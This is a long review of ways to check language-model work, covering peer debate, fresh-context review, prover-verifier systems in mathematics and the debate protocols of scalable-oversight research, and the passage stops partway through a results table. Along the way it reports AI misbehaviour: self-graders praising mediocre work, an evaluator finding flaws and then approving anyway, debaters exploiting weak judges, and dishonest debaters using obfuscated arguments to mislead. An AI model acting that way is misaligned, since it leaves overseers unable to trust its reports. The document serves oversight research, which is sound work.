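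On hard questions, where the models were right about half the time, Zhu and colleagues found that stated confidence before training was little better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen and 0.64 for Llama. Training raised both figures to about 0.75, which is enough to push beliefs in the right direction on average. However, given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would still come with more confidence about a quarter of the time. Stated confidence also still differed from actual accuracy by about 15 to 17 percentage points.

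The share of separately sampled answers that agreed with a given answer, which is what a vote counts, was a better signal and required no discussion. Its AUROC was 0.85 for both models. Zhu and colleagues don't report a vote over all ten starting answers, or one that weights the first answers by confidence, so it's unclear how much of their gain required a debate.

Their sample debate suggests that confidence isn't the whole mechanism either. The question was which phase the Moon must be in if it sets at noon, and the answer is third quarter. Two agents said waning crescent, with confidence 2 and 3. Two said full, both with confidence 3. One gave the right answer with confidence 2. Adding up the confidence scores would have made "full" the winner. But one of the agents that had said "full" switched to third quarter because it found the correct agent's reasoning more precise, and it raised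 its confidence to 8. Its explanation was muddled, but it followed an argument even though the count and the confidence scores both favored other answers, and the counting model leaves out this kind of update.

*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach but weights agents differently. In its method, AceMAD, each agent states its own belief and predicts the average belief of the others, and agents that predict well gain influence. The idea is that an agent that has avoided a common mistake will often correctly predict that the others will make it, while agents making the mistake predict that everyone will agree with them.

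The tests of AceMAD used questions that a single agent usually got wrong, on which a vote is bound to do badly. With GPT-4o-mini, the vote averaged 19.0% over six benchmarks, the best ordinary debate 29.6%, and AceMAD 39.0% after two rounds. The paper reports an average of 49.9% after three rounds, but the six benchmark scores average 43.3%. Results with the larger Qwen3-235B were erratic. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 69.7% after two rounds to 27.1% after three.

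AceMAD's formula gives more weight to an agent that knows it is in the minority, whether or not its answer is right. Suppose four agents are certain of one answer and expect full agreement, while a fifth is certain of another and expects to be alone. The fifth predicts the others perfectly, and each of the four is slightly off. If none of them changes its mind, the fifth outvotes the other four after three rounds. This will often improve the result on questions chosen because the usual answer is wrong, but it could worsen the result on ordinary questions, where the majority is usually right.

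## The case for a reviewer who has not seen the work being done

Voting and peer debate both need several answers to one question, but a finished program or report usually exists in a single version, and its owner wants to know what is wrong with it. The quickest check is to ask the session that made it. Supporters of fresh-context review think this session judges its own work badly, in large part because the conversation that produced the work is still in its context.

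### Three premises

The argument starts from the idea that the production history anchors the reviewer by pulling later judgments toward earlier text. By the time a model finishes the working-day function, the conversation may contain a plan, a comment that `range` covers the whole period, and a user's "looks good". A model continuing this text tends to write something consistent with it. Course slides from UT Austin call agreement "the easy continuation" here. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, suggest a similar mechanism for proofs, in which a long record of reasoning toward a wrong solution may act as supporting evidence and make the solution look more probable to the model. A new session reads the solution without that record. It also doesn't see the work as its own earlier turn, and seeing it that way may by itself make a model more lenient.

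A long history also draws a reviewer's attention away from the work. This problem, called context rot, would hurt a review even if nothing in the history favored the work. Song puts a typical production session at more than 50,000 tokens and a review of the finished file at about 5,000. But context rot is no reason to start a new session after a short conversation, and the problem should shrink as models get better at using long contexts.

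Removing the history helps only if the finished work contains what the reviewer needs to judge it. A mathematical proof comes closest to this, because the problem statement defines what counts as success. Code is further from it. OpenAI points out that a reviewer of real code often has an incomplete specification and must avoid being too sure of what the developer intended. Still, a gap can be worth reporting, because if a reviewer can't tell why a function leaves out the last day, the next programmer to use it probably can't either.

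### How far human review is a guide

Song compares fresh-context review to code review, peer review and editing. In all three, someone other than the author checks the work because the author knows too much. An author who remembers what an ambiguous line was for may not notice that it is ambiguous. An outsider, like a model in a new session, has only what is on the page.

But a new session of the same model has the same weights, so it lacks the different training and experience that an outside reviewer also brings. For example, a fresh session reviewed the draft of Song's own paper and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables, but it didn't question the references. When Song told another session to check them, it found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The first published version still had at least two serious mistakes. It wrongly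 reported that the ranking of the methods was the same in every run, and it credited another paper with figures that aren't in it.

Human code reviewers are also rarely strangers to a project. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, note that much of what reviewers check is specific to their organization. Peer reviewers do come from outside, but they read a paper written for outsiders, with a methods section, and a code change seldom comes with anything similar.

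A reviewer who has not seen the work being done is easier to arrange for a model than for a person. A person can't forget having written something, so an organization has to find and pay somebody else to review it, whereas a model can review its own work without that memory in a new session.

### Four reviewers and 150 planted errors

Song tested the argument on 30 files with Korean text: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the files and planted five errors in each. The errors were a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, something that wouldn't work in the intended setting, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission. One function for counting Korean business days treated Saturdays as working days. One script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

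The same model then reviewed every file three times under each of four conditions. In self-review, it had the full production history. In repeated self-review, it also had its first review and reviewed the file again. In the other two conditions, it started in a fresh context, with either the file and the prompt that had produced it or the file alone. These are the averages, with precision, recall and F1 in percent.

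| Reviewer | Findings per file | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, file only | 4.5 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Self-review | 5.6 | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh, file and original prompt | 4.3 | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Repeated self-review | 5.5 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh reviewer scored highest, but its lead over a single self-review was only 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). It found slightly fewer of the errors than the single self-review and made fewer false reports. Its lead over the fresh reviewer with the prompt was larger but also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Only its lead over repeated self-review was significant (*p* = 0.004 after correcting for three comparisons).

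These figures come from the paper's second version, which Song published after rechecking the records. The first version reported that the fresh reviewer was significantly better than all three alternatives, and put self-review at about 24.5. Secondary summaries often repeat those claims, and so does Song's follow-up paper.

The main reason for the change is the third self-review run. The session that managed the experiment had copied the reviews into structured files, and the raw model output no longer exists. In the third run, 92% of the error descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song couldn't confirm that a reviewer had produced them and dropped the run. It was the lowest-scoring self-review run, and including it would make all three differences significant. The other runs have no raw output either, so they are also unverified.

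The scores also vary a great deal between runs (F1 in percent).

| Reviewer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, file only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Self-review | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4, excluded |
| Fresh, file and original prompt | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Repeated self-review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

The fresh reviewer ranks first only in run 1, the only run that the first version tested for significance. Even the robust result, the fresh reviewer's lead over repeated self-review, comes mostly from that run. The lead was 18.5 points in run 1, 2.5 in run 2, and slightly negative in run 3. Nobody knows why the fresh reviewer did so well in run 1.

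Language also confounds every comparison between a self-review and a fresh review, because both kinds of self-review continued in Korean while the fresh reviewers wrote in English. The model may reason better in English, which would favor the fresh reviewers. But the automatic scoring compared keywords in each finding with a Korean description of the planted error, which would lower their scores. The net effect could favor either kind of review.

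Song also doesn't explain how the self-reviewers got the production conversation. According to the paper, every review ran in a subprocess that starts with an empty context.

So the experiment gives some support to the narrow claim that someone who wants a second look should take it in a new session. It doesn't establish that a fresh review beats a single self-review. It also doesn't measure how much a fresh review would add to an existing self-review, because Song didn't track which errors each reviewer caught. If they caught different errors, doing both could be worthwhile even with equal scores.

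### A second pass over the same files

Human reviewers often ask the author questions and then review the work again. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) used the same model and files to test whether this helps a fresh reviewer. All reviews were in Korean this time, which removed the language problem.

In the full procedure, a fresh reviewer lists errors and writes questions. Another new session answers the questions, and a further reviewer gets the file with the questions and answers and looks for more errors. In one variant the later reviewer gets the questions without the answers, and in another it gets only the file, like the first reviewer. The table shows averages per file.

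| Procedure | Real errors found | False positives | Duplicates | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.297 | 0.529 | 0.376 |
| Second pass with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.197 | 0.591 | 0.293 |
| Second pass with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.204 | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| Independent second pass | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.168 | 0.620 | 0.263 |

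A single pass has the highest F1, and its lead over both the full procedure and the independent second pass is highly significant. Song attributes this to "false positive pressure", in which a reviewer that has already reported the easy errors invents some when asked for more.

Added pressure can't explain the worst result in the table, because the independent second reviewer didn't know there had been a first review. Its score is low because Song pooled the findings from both passes. Pooling can add real errors without removing any, so recall rises. But most of the real errors from the second pass are already in the first list, while each pass brings its own false positives, about 5 from the first and 4.5 from the second.

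Song also counts repeated reports of the same real error against precision, though these would be easy to merge. With the repeats removed, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 0.41 for one pass, 0.37 with questions and answers, and 0.35 for two independent passes. One pass still scores highest, but its lead over two independent passes shrinks by nearly half.

Extra reviews can also filter findings instead of adding to them. Suppose each review has a 50% chance of reporting any given real error and a 20% chance of reporting any given false alarm. Counting only the findings that at least two of three independent reviews report keeps recall at 50% and cuts the chance of each false alarm from 20% to about 10%.

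Song tried this rule on the three runs of the single-pass review, and F1 rose from 0.376 to 0.393, the best score in the study. The gain took three times the work of a single run and was much smaller than in the example, probably because sessions of the same model tend to raise the same false alarms and miss the same errors. Song didn't test a second session whose only job is to refute the first one's findings.

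F1 may also be the wrong measure. The independent second pass found 0.43 more real errors per file but also raised about 4.5 more false alarms. That's a bad tradeoff for a presentation script, but it might be a good one for code that handles payments.

The question-and-answer result is also limited because the session that answered the questions had only the file and the questions, with no information about how the work was made. Asking the real author why a line is there might reveal more, but it could also bring back the anchoring that the new session was meant to avoid.

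A pilot test gave some direct evidence that conversation distracts a reviewer. When Song asked reviewers to check the author's answers as well as the file, they started criticizing the answers instead. In one case, three of four new findings were about the answers. Telling reviewers to treat the answers as background and not to criticize them reduced false positives only from 11.4 to 10.5 per file.

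The baseline F1 of 0.376 isn't comparable with the 28.6% from the earlier experiment. Song attributes the increase to a better scoring program. But reviewers also reported twice as many findings per file this time, 9.3 instead of 4.5, so the reviews must have changed too.

### Separate reviewers in practice

Developers already use fresh-context review, even though better experiments are still needed. Kleene, a code review system at the Japanese company GA technologies, is an unusually well-documented example. A developer runs it on a change before colleagues see it. Kleene starts three types of reviewer, none of which receives the main session's conversation history. One type works from the source code alone, another consults external sources, and the third reads rules that a language model extracted from colleagues' past review comments.

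Kleene removes the history but adds other material. In a small test by Asada and colleagues, a fresh reviewer caught 3 of 10 problems when given no rule or past comment, and all 10 when given the relevant rule. Evidently, the finished code didn't contain everything the reviewer needed to judge it.

Kleene also filters heavily. Before reporting an issue, a reviewer has to decide whether it could cause a fault or future maintenance work, whether it affects others who write the same pattern, and whether the grounds would persuade the developer. The main session then merges duplicates. Over 65 days and 942 sessions, the reviewers produced 13,287 comments and Kleene withheld about 42% of them. Asada and colleagues could trace 1,799 comments to a rule. Kleene withheld 914 of these, and the records link 190 of the other 885 to a code change.

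These records show that a company can run such a system at scale, and at which stages comments are dropped. They can't show whether withholding the history helped, because no reviewer had the history for comparison. They also don't show whether the withheld comments were wrong, how many errors no reviewer caught, or whether a recorded change was an improvement. In automatic mode, Kleene makes the changes itself.

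Anthropic advises developers to have one session write code and another review it, because the new session "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". It considers this more important the longer Claude has worked unattended. It also recommends telling the reviewer to flag only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements, since developers who act on every finding end up with needless layers of code and tests for impossible cases. In an Anthropic course on code review, teams define in advance which findings are important and which are minor, and no finding by itself approves or blocks a change.

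An engineering post from Anthropic gives a more cautious account of what separation achieves. Its author built a system in which one agent writes an application and another tests it in a browser. Agents asked to grade their own work praised it even when it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was still lenient, and in early runs it found real problems and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. The author fixed this over several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its prompt. The author still argues for separation because it is much easier to make a standalone evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

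The same post describes a test in which a single agent and the full system each built a tool for making video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to input. The full system's game worked, but it cost over 20 times as much, and the system also had a planning agent and a more detailed specification. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably alone. It still helped on harder tasks, such as building a music program, where it found that the record button didn't capture any sound.

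UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, another set of course slides, adds rules for the review and what happens after it. The reviewer can read the files but not change them, and doesn't receive the author's diagnosis of the problem. The author has to answer every finding once, by fixing it, investigating it, acknowledging it or citing evidence against it. If the author and reviewer still disagree about a serious problem after a fixed number of rounds, a person decides. These rules deal with false positives without assuming the reviewer is right.

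### Provers and verifiers in mathematics

A proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, so mathematics should suit a reviewer who hasn't seen how the proof was written. Many systems for proving theorems now use such a reviewer. An early example is the pipeline in Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which works on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its verifier is told to report errors without repairing them, to separate errors that break the argument from steps that only lack justification, and to stop checking anything that depends on a broken step.

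Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematical research, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser that take turns until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts. Feng and colleagues chose this design because the model could recognize flaws it had missed while writing a solution, once they separated the solution from its reasoning and prompted the model carefully. They suggest two explanations: the reasoning lends the solution misleading support, as the anchoring premise holds, or training rewards a model for guessing or bluffing when it has to produce an answer. If the second explanation is right, changing the task from solving to checking may matter more than removing the reasoning.

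On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% and beat Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system with the same base model, even when Deep Think used more computation. Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think on 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved 8 with about twice the computation Aletheia used. But they chose those problems because Aletheia had solved all 13, so the comparison favors it. Aletheia also revises its solutions, so neither test isolates the effect of a separate verifier.

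The verifier's mistakes are easier to see in the larger study those 13 problems came from. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open, and returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The verifier could still be useful, because when very few attempts are right, even a verifier that rejects most of the wrong ones can pass more wrong proofs than right ones. Feng and colleagues used a weaker base model for this study than for the olympiad test.

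Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 relied on an interpretation of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. So even in mathematics, the written problem doesn't always include everything a reviewer needs.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more directly on the effect of a separate context. It describes an open-source system for proving new results. When one session both wrote and checked a proof, it tended to accept its own arguments. Checking the proof in a separate call to the same model removed the history of writing it, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. An and colleagues attribute these misses to the reasoning habits that the two calls share.

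The final version of QED gives its verifiers only the problem and the proof. A structural check first compares the problem statement word by word with the original, looks for missing parts and verifies citations. A second check then goes through the mathematics step by step. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17.

That is a good result for a verifier with the same weights as the prover, and it suggests that the early version's leniency wasn't inevitable. But the sample is small. Even if 16% of accepted proofs were wrong in the long run, 17 independent ones would all be correct about 5% of the time. QED solved only 5 of its 18 research projects, so many of the 17 are probably proofs of the same results. An and colleagues don't report how many correct proofs the verifier rejected, and a stronger model may account for part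 of the improvement.

Other systems differ in what they let the verifier see. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical computer science, scores finished proofs with three separate GPT-5.5 sessions that receive only the original problem and the final proof. At least two have to pass the proof. The verifier in *ReasFlow* (2026), a research assistant for applied mathematics, also receives previously proved lemmas and the cited references, which it needs to check steps that rely on earlier results. Neither design needs the prover's failed attempts. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), DeepSeekMath-V2 goes beyond separate prompts by training a verifier and another model to check the verifier.

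A proof can mislead even a reviewer who has not seen how it was produced. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses the term "context poisoning" for plausible statements inside a proof that hide a faulty justification. A new session can't remove these statements, because they are part of the work under review. The paper's remedy is to have the model write out the details of every step instead of looking for flaws in the proof as a whole. This may reveal that a step that sounds convincing in one sentence can't be validly written out in full.

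## The case for two opposed debaters and a judge

A reviewer with a fresh context has to find the flaws in a piece of work by itself, and it isn't penalized for missing one. In a judged debate, a second model searches for flaws and wins by finding one, so the judge only has to decide whether the flaw is real.

Irving and colleagues proposed a training game in which two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the debater that "said the most useful true thing", and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. After training, a developer can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

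The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that's true, false answers tend to lose, and training pushes both debaters toward true answers with convincing support. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, since it could hold for only some questions and judges.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose two debaters are asked where a traveler should go on vacation. One says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices and weather, but the debate follows a single line of argument because each debater uses its turn on the point most likely to win.

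Counting primes shows the narrowing more exactly. Irving and colleagues describe the method for enormous ranges, but it also works for small ones. Suppose debater A claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. A has to split its count between the two halves of the range, and debater B picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | A's count | True count | A's split | B picks |
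|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 + 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 + 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 + 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 91 |

The judge checks only that each split adds up and whether 91 is prime, so it never needs the true counts. Since 91 = 7 × 13, B wins. A would still have lost with different splits, because when a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong. Six splits settle a question about 100 numbers, and 20 would settle one about a million.

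Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge that can do only a modest amount of computation can decide any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also questions whether this result applies to supervising trained models, and argues that the theory should focus on what models can learn.

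*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dispute over a large code change might narrow. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The code's author traces the function on that input, and the critic disputes one library call in the trace. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now check which version is in production without reading the rest of the change.

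### Why the debaters compete and the judge doesn't

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that a model would need a training incentive to seek the truth before it could replace the two advocates as a neutral expert, the role a magistrate has in some legal systems. Creating that incentive, they point out, is the original problem. If developers can't tell whether a report is true or only convincing, they will end up rewarding models for being convincing.

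Rewarding both debaters for being honest doesn't work. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward. When only one can win, a debater gains by exposing the other's lie, even if both are copies of the same model. Using copies also avoids a common complaint about adversarial trials, that the side with the better lawyer has an advantage.

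A lack of objections is also stronger evidence when it comes from an opponent. A reviewer that reports no problems may not have looked hard. If a capable opponent would win by finding a problem and still can't, the work is more likely to be sound, at least where it's possible to find problems.

The judge has to be separate from the debaters because its verdict is the reward they are trained on. In peer debate, the agents that argue also vote, and if debaters in training did that, they would be grading themselves. A separate judge also has no earlier answer to defend. It can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

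But the judge still has to get the final step right. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe what they want to hear, or lose track of a long debate about unfamiliar concepts. Some questions also depend on many weak pieces of evidence, which are hard to weigh when the debate follows only one line of argument. Training can make a weak judge a bigger problem, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that current models will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

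### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, B always knew which half was wrong, but for a large enough range, no real debater could work that out. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that this kind of problem came up when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

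Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A quick test proves it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims it has none, and splits the claim into "none below *X*" and "none above *X*". The honest debater knows at least one part is false, but reliably identifying a false part would amount to factoring the number.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognize this trick. The physics arguments were harder to spot. A debater builds one by adding many plausible subclaims, each probably true if the debater's answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if it is wrong. With enough subclaims, some are probably false, and the debater can use them to support a false conclusion. If 1 step in 200 is false, checking a random step finds it only 0.5% of the time. The judge can't just distrust long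 arguments, because honest ones can be equally long, and a dishonest opponent can always say there must be a mistake in them somewhere.

They concluded that debate can establish only arguments small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter. They also think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

The original theory assumed an honest debater that could simulate an exponential number of steps. In an early reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced rules that let the honest debater win with a feasible number. The drawback is that debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check. For code, that would mean documenting why every part works.

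Prover-estimator debate, the newer protocol, keeps the narrowing but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. It works as follows.

1. The prover states a claim and breaks it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the same way.
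4. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining subclaim.

The prover earns points if the estimator's numbers are wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they are wrong in the other direction. Before the last round, the numbers count as wrong if they are inconsistent with the estimator's next set.

To see why hiding a flaw no longer pays, suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator says that the claim as a whole is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, says that 90% is too low, and human judgment settles it. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. Otherwise it loses 0.9. Its average gain is

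0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

But the same uncertainty can make a true claim lose. If a proof has 100 essential steps, the estimator can label the conclusion false while giving each step a 99% chance of being true. An honest prover can identify every step as true, but it can gain only 0.01 by asserting that any one of them is true.

So the honest prover needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *ρ*-stability: if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives *ρ* = 4. For the 100-step proof, *ρ* = 100. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that's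 about 64 debates for the drug studies and a million for the proof.

The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it might have to defend. The estimator can counter a dishonest prover without either condition, but it needs more computation than the prover. The bound on this extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so in practice the theory covers only rounds with a few subclaims. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, and they assume that training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator adapts to a fixed prover. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists the averaging and this weaker type of equilibrium as limitations. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which the current version fixes by changing the definition of stability.

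When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim, even if it's true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but this rule excludes many ordinary proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and using debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody yet knows how often such arguments are stable in practice.

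### Early experiments with hidden evidence

In the first test of debate, Irving and colleagues trained a small judge program to recognize images of handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true label and the other a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate. When the lying debater didn't have to name its digit in advance, the judge's accuracy after a debate fell to 74.4%. The experiment had no condition with a single helpful debater, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from opposition and how much from better-chosen pixels.

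Later experiments replaced the picture with a science fiction story of several thousand words. Only the debaters could read it, and the judge chose between two answers to a question about it. Debaters could quote the story, and the software marked genuine quotes as verified. In consultancy, a single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent. The last two rows come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024).

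| Debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Michael and colleagues recruited many of their debaters from a university debate team. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time, which helps explain why adding an opponent didn't help in the second row. The 10-point gap with human debaters is only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the conditions ran partly in different months with different participants. Obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem, but they are harder to make about a short story with checkable quotes than about physics.

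Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is the best early evidence for Irving's central claim, because the extra skill helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than it helped the opponent.

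It's hard to tell whether judges in these experiments benefited from better reasoning or simply from seeing parts of the story. A judge that scores 48% on a two-way choice does no better than guessing, and one well-chosen quote can give away the answer. When Khan and colleagues let debaters use only quotes, the model judge did better than with quotes and arguments together, and it did worst with arguments alone. Additional rounds, which give debaters more chances to rebut each other, didn't help.

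The opponent did matter, since judges were less accurate with human consultants than with human debaters, even though the consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round. But in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it. These experiments show that competition brings out evidence, which helps a judge that lacks facts, but a judge that has all the facts and can't follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help.

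### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested that second situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters. On three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better on these tasks with the debate than with neither the debate nor the article. Giving the judge the article worked better still.

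On five text tasks, including math, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Compared with answering directly, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (*p* = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (*p* = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B less accurate. It also lowered accuracy when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself. On a ninth task, which used images, the difference wasn't significant.

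Debate beat consultancy on the text tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A fairer version let the model choose which answer to defend. Judges caught its wrong choices much more often when an opponent argued back, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct ones.

Kenton and colleagues only prompted existing models to argue, so their results don't test debate as a training method, but they do raise a doubt about the judge. The team read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, and in 11 the cause was the judge's own logical error. Often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw, but the judge failed to use it. The title of a newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), suggests that people may do better at this.

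## Does discussion beat the same computation without it?

Agents in a peer debate exchange arguments, but they also use more computation than a single agent would. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to compare the debate with a system that uses the same amount of computation without discussion. Du and colleagues didn't do this in the original experiment.

### What counts as the same computation

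Two controls are useful. The first is a majority vote over more answers, and a debate that beats it improves on extra sampling. In the second, each agent revises its own answer as often as a debater would but never sees the other agents' answers. If debate beats this control, what the other agents wrote must have contributed to the gain, because both groups revised equally often.

Experimenters also have to choose a unit for measuring computation. Ferreira and colleagues used the number of answers generated. Their debates, which produced nine answers each, beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but did not beat a vote among nine answers.

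Measuring computation by the number of answers favors debate, because it leaves out the text the agents read. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten debating agents wrote about 2,400 tokens per math problem and read 15,800, while ten agents revising alone wrote about 2,300 and read 3,100.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) makes a formal argument based on the space that other agents' replies take up in an agent's context. Suppose an agent has 8,000 tokens of context, and the question and instructions take up 1,000. That leaves 7,000 for reasoning if the agent works alone, but only 3,800 if it reads four replies of 800 tokens each. If more room for reasoning never hurts, voting does at least as well as debate, unless the replies let the agent solve problems it couldn't have solved alone, however long it reasoned. Current models rarely run out of context on a single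 question, so the argument applies better to a limit on cost.

*PACE* (2026) measured how the accuracy of a vote grows from 1 to 16 answers, then compared debate with a vote that used the same number of tokens, counting those read and those written. With Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, debate scored 1.5 points lower than the vote, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 higher. Mixture-of-agents, where a model combines several answers into a new one, scored 7.2 points lower.

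By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that, at equal computation on two benchmarks, one of them MMLU-Pro, debate beat the vote by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. As Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the multi-agent study estimated computation from running time, and the 1.3 points are within its stated uncertainty. The choice of unit may explain part of the conflict. A model reads text much faster than it writes it, so debate's long prompts use up less of a time limit than of a token limit.

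### Ten agents, together and apart

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the second control. Groups of ten identical agents answered a question, revised their answers twice and voted. In the debate condition, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers and reasoning. In another, each saw only its own previous answer. In the third, each saw other agents' solutions to unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text has the same effect.

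GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
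| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
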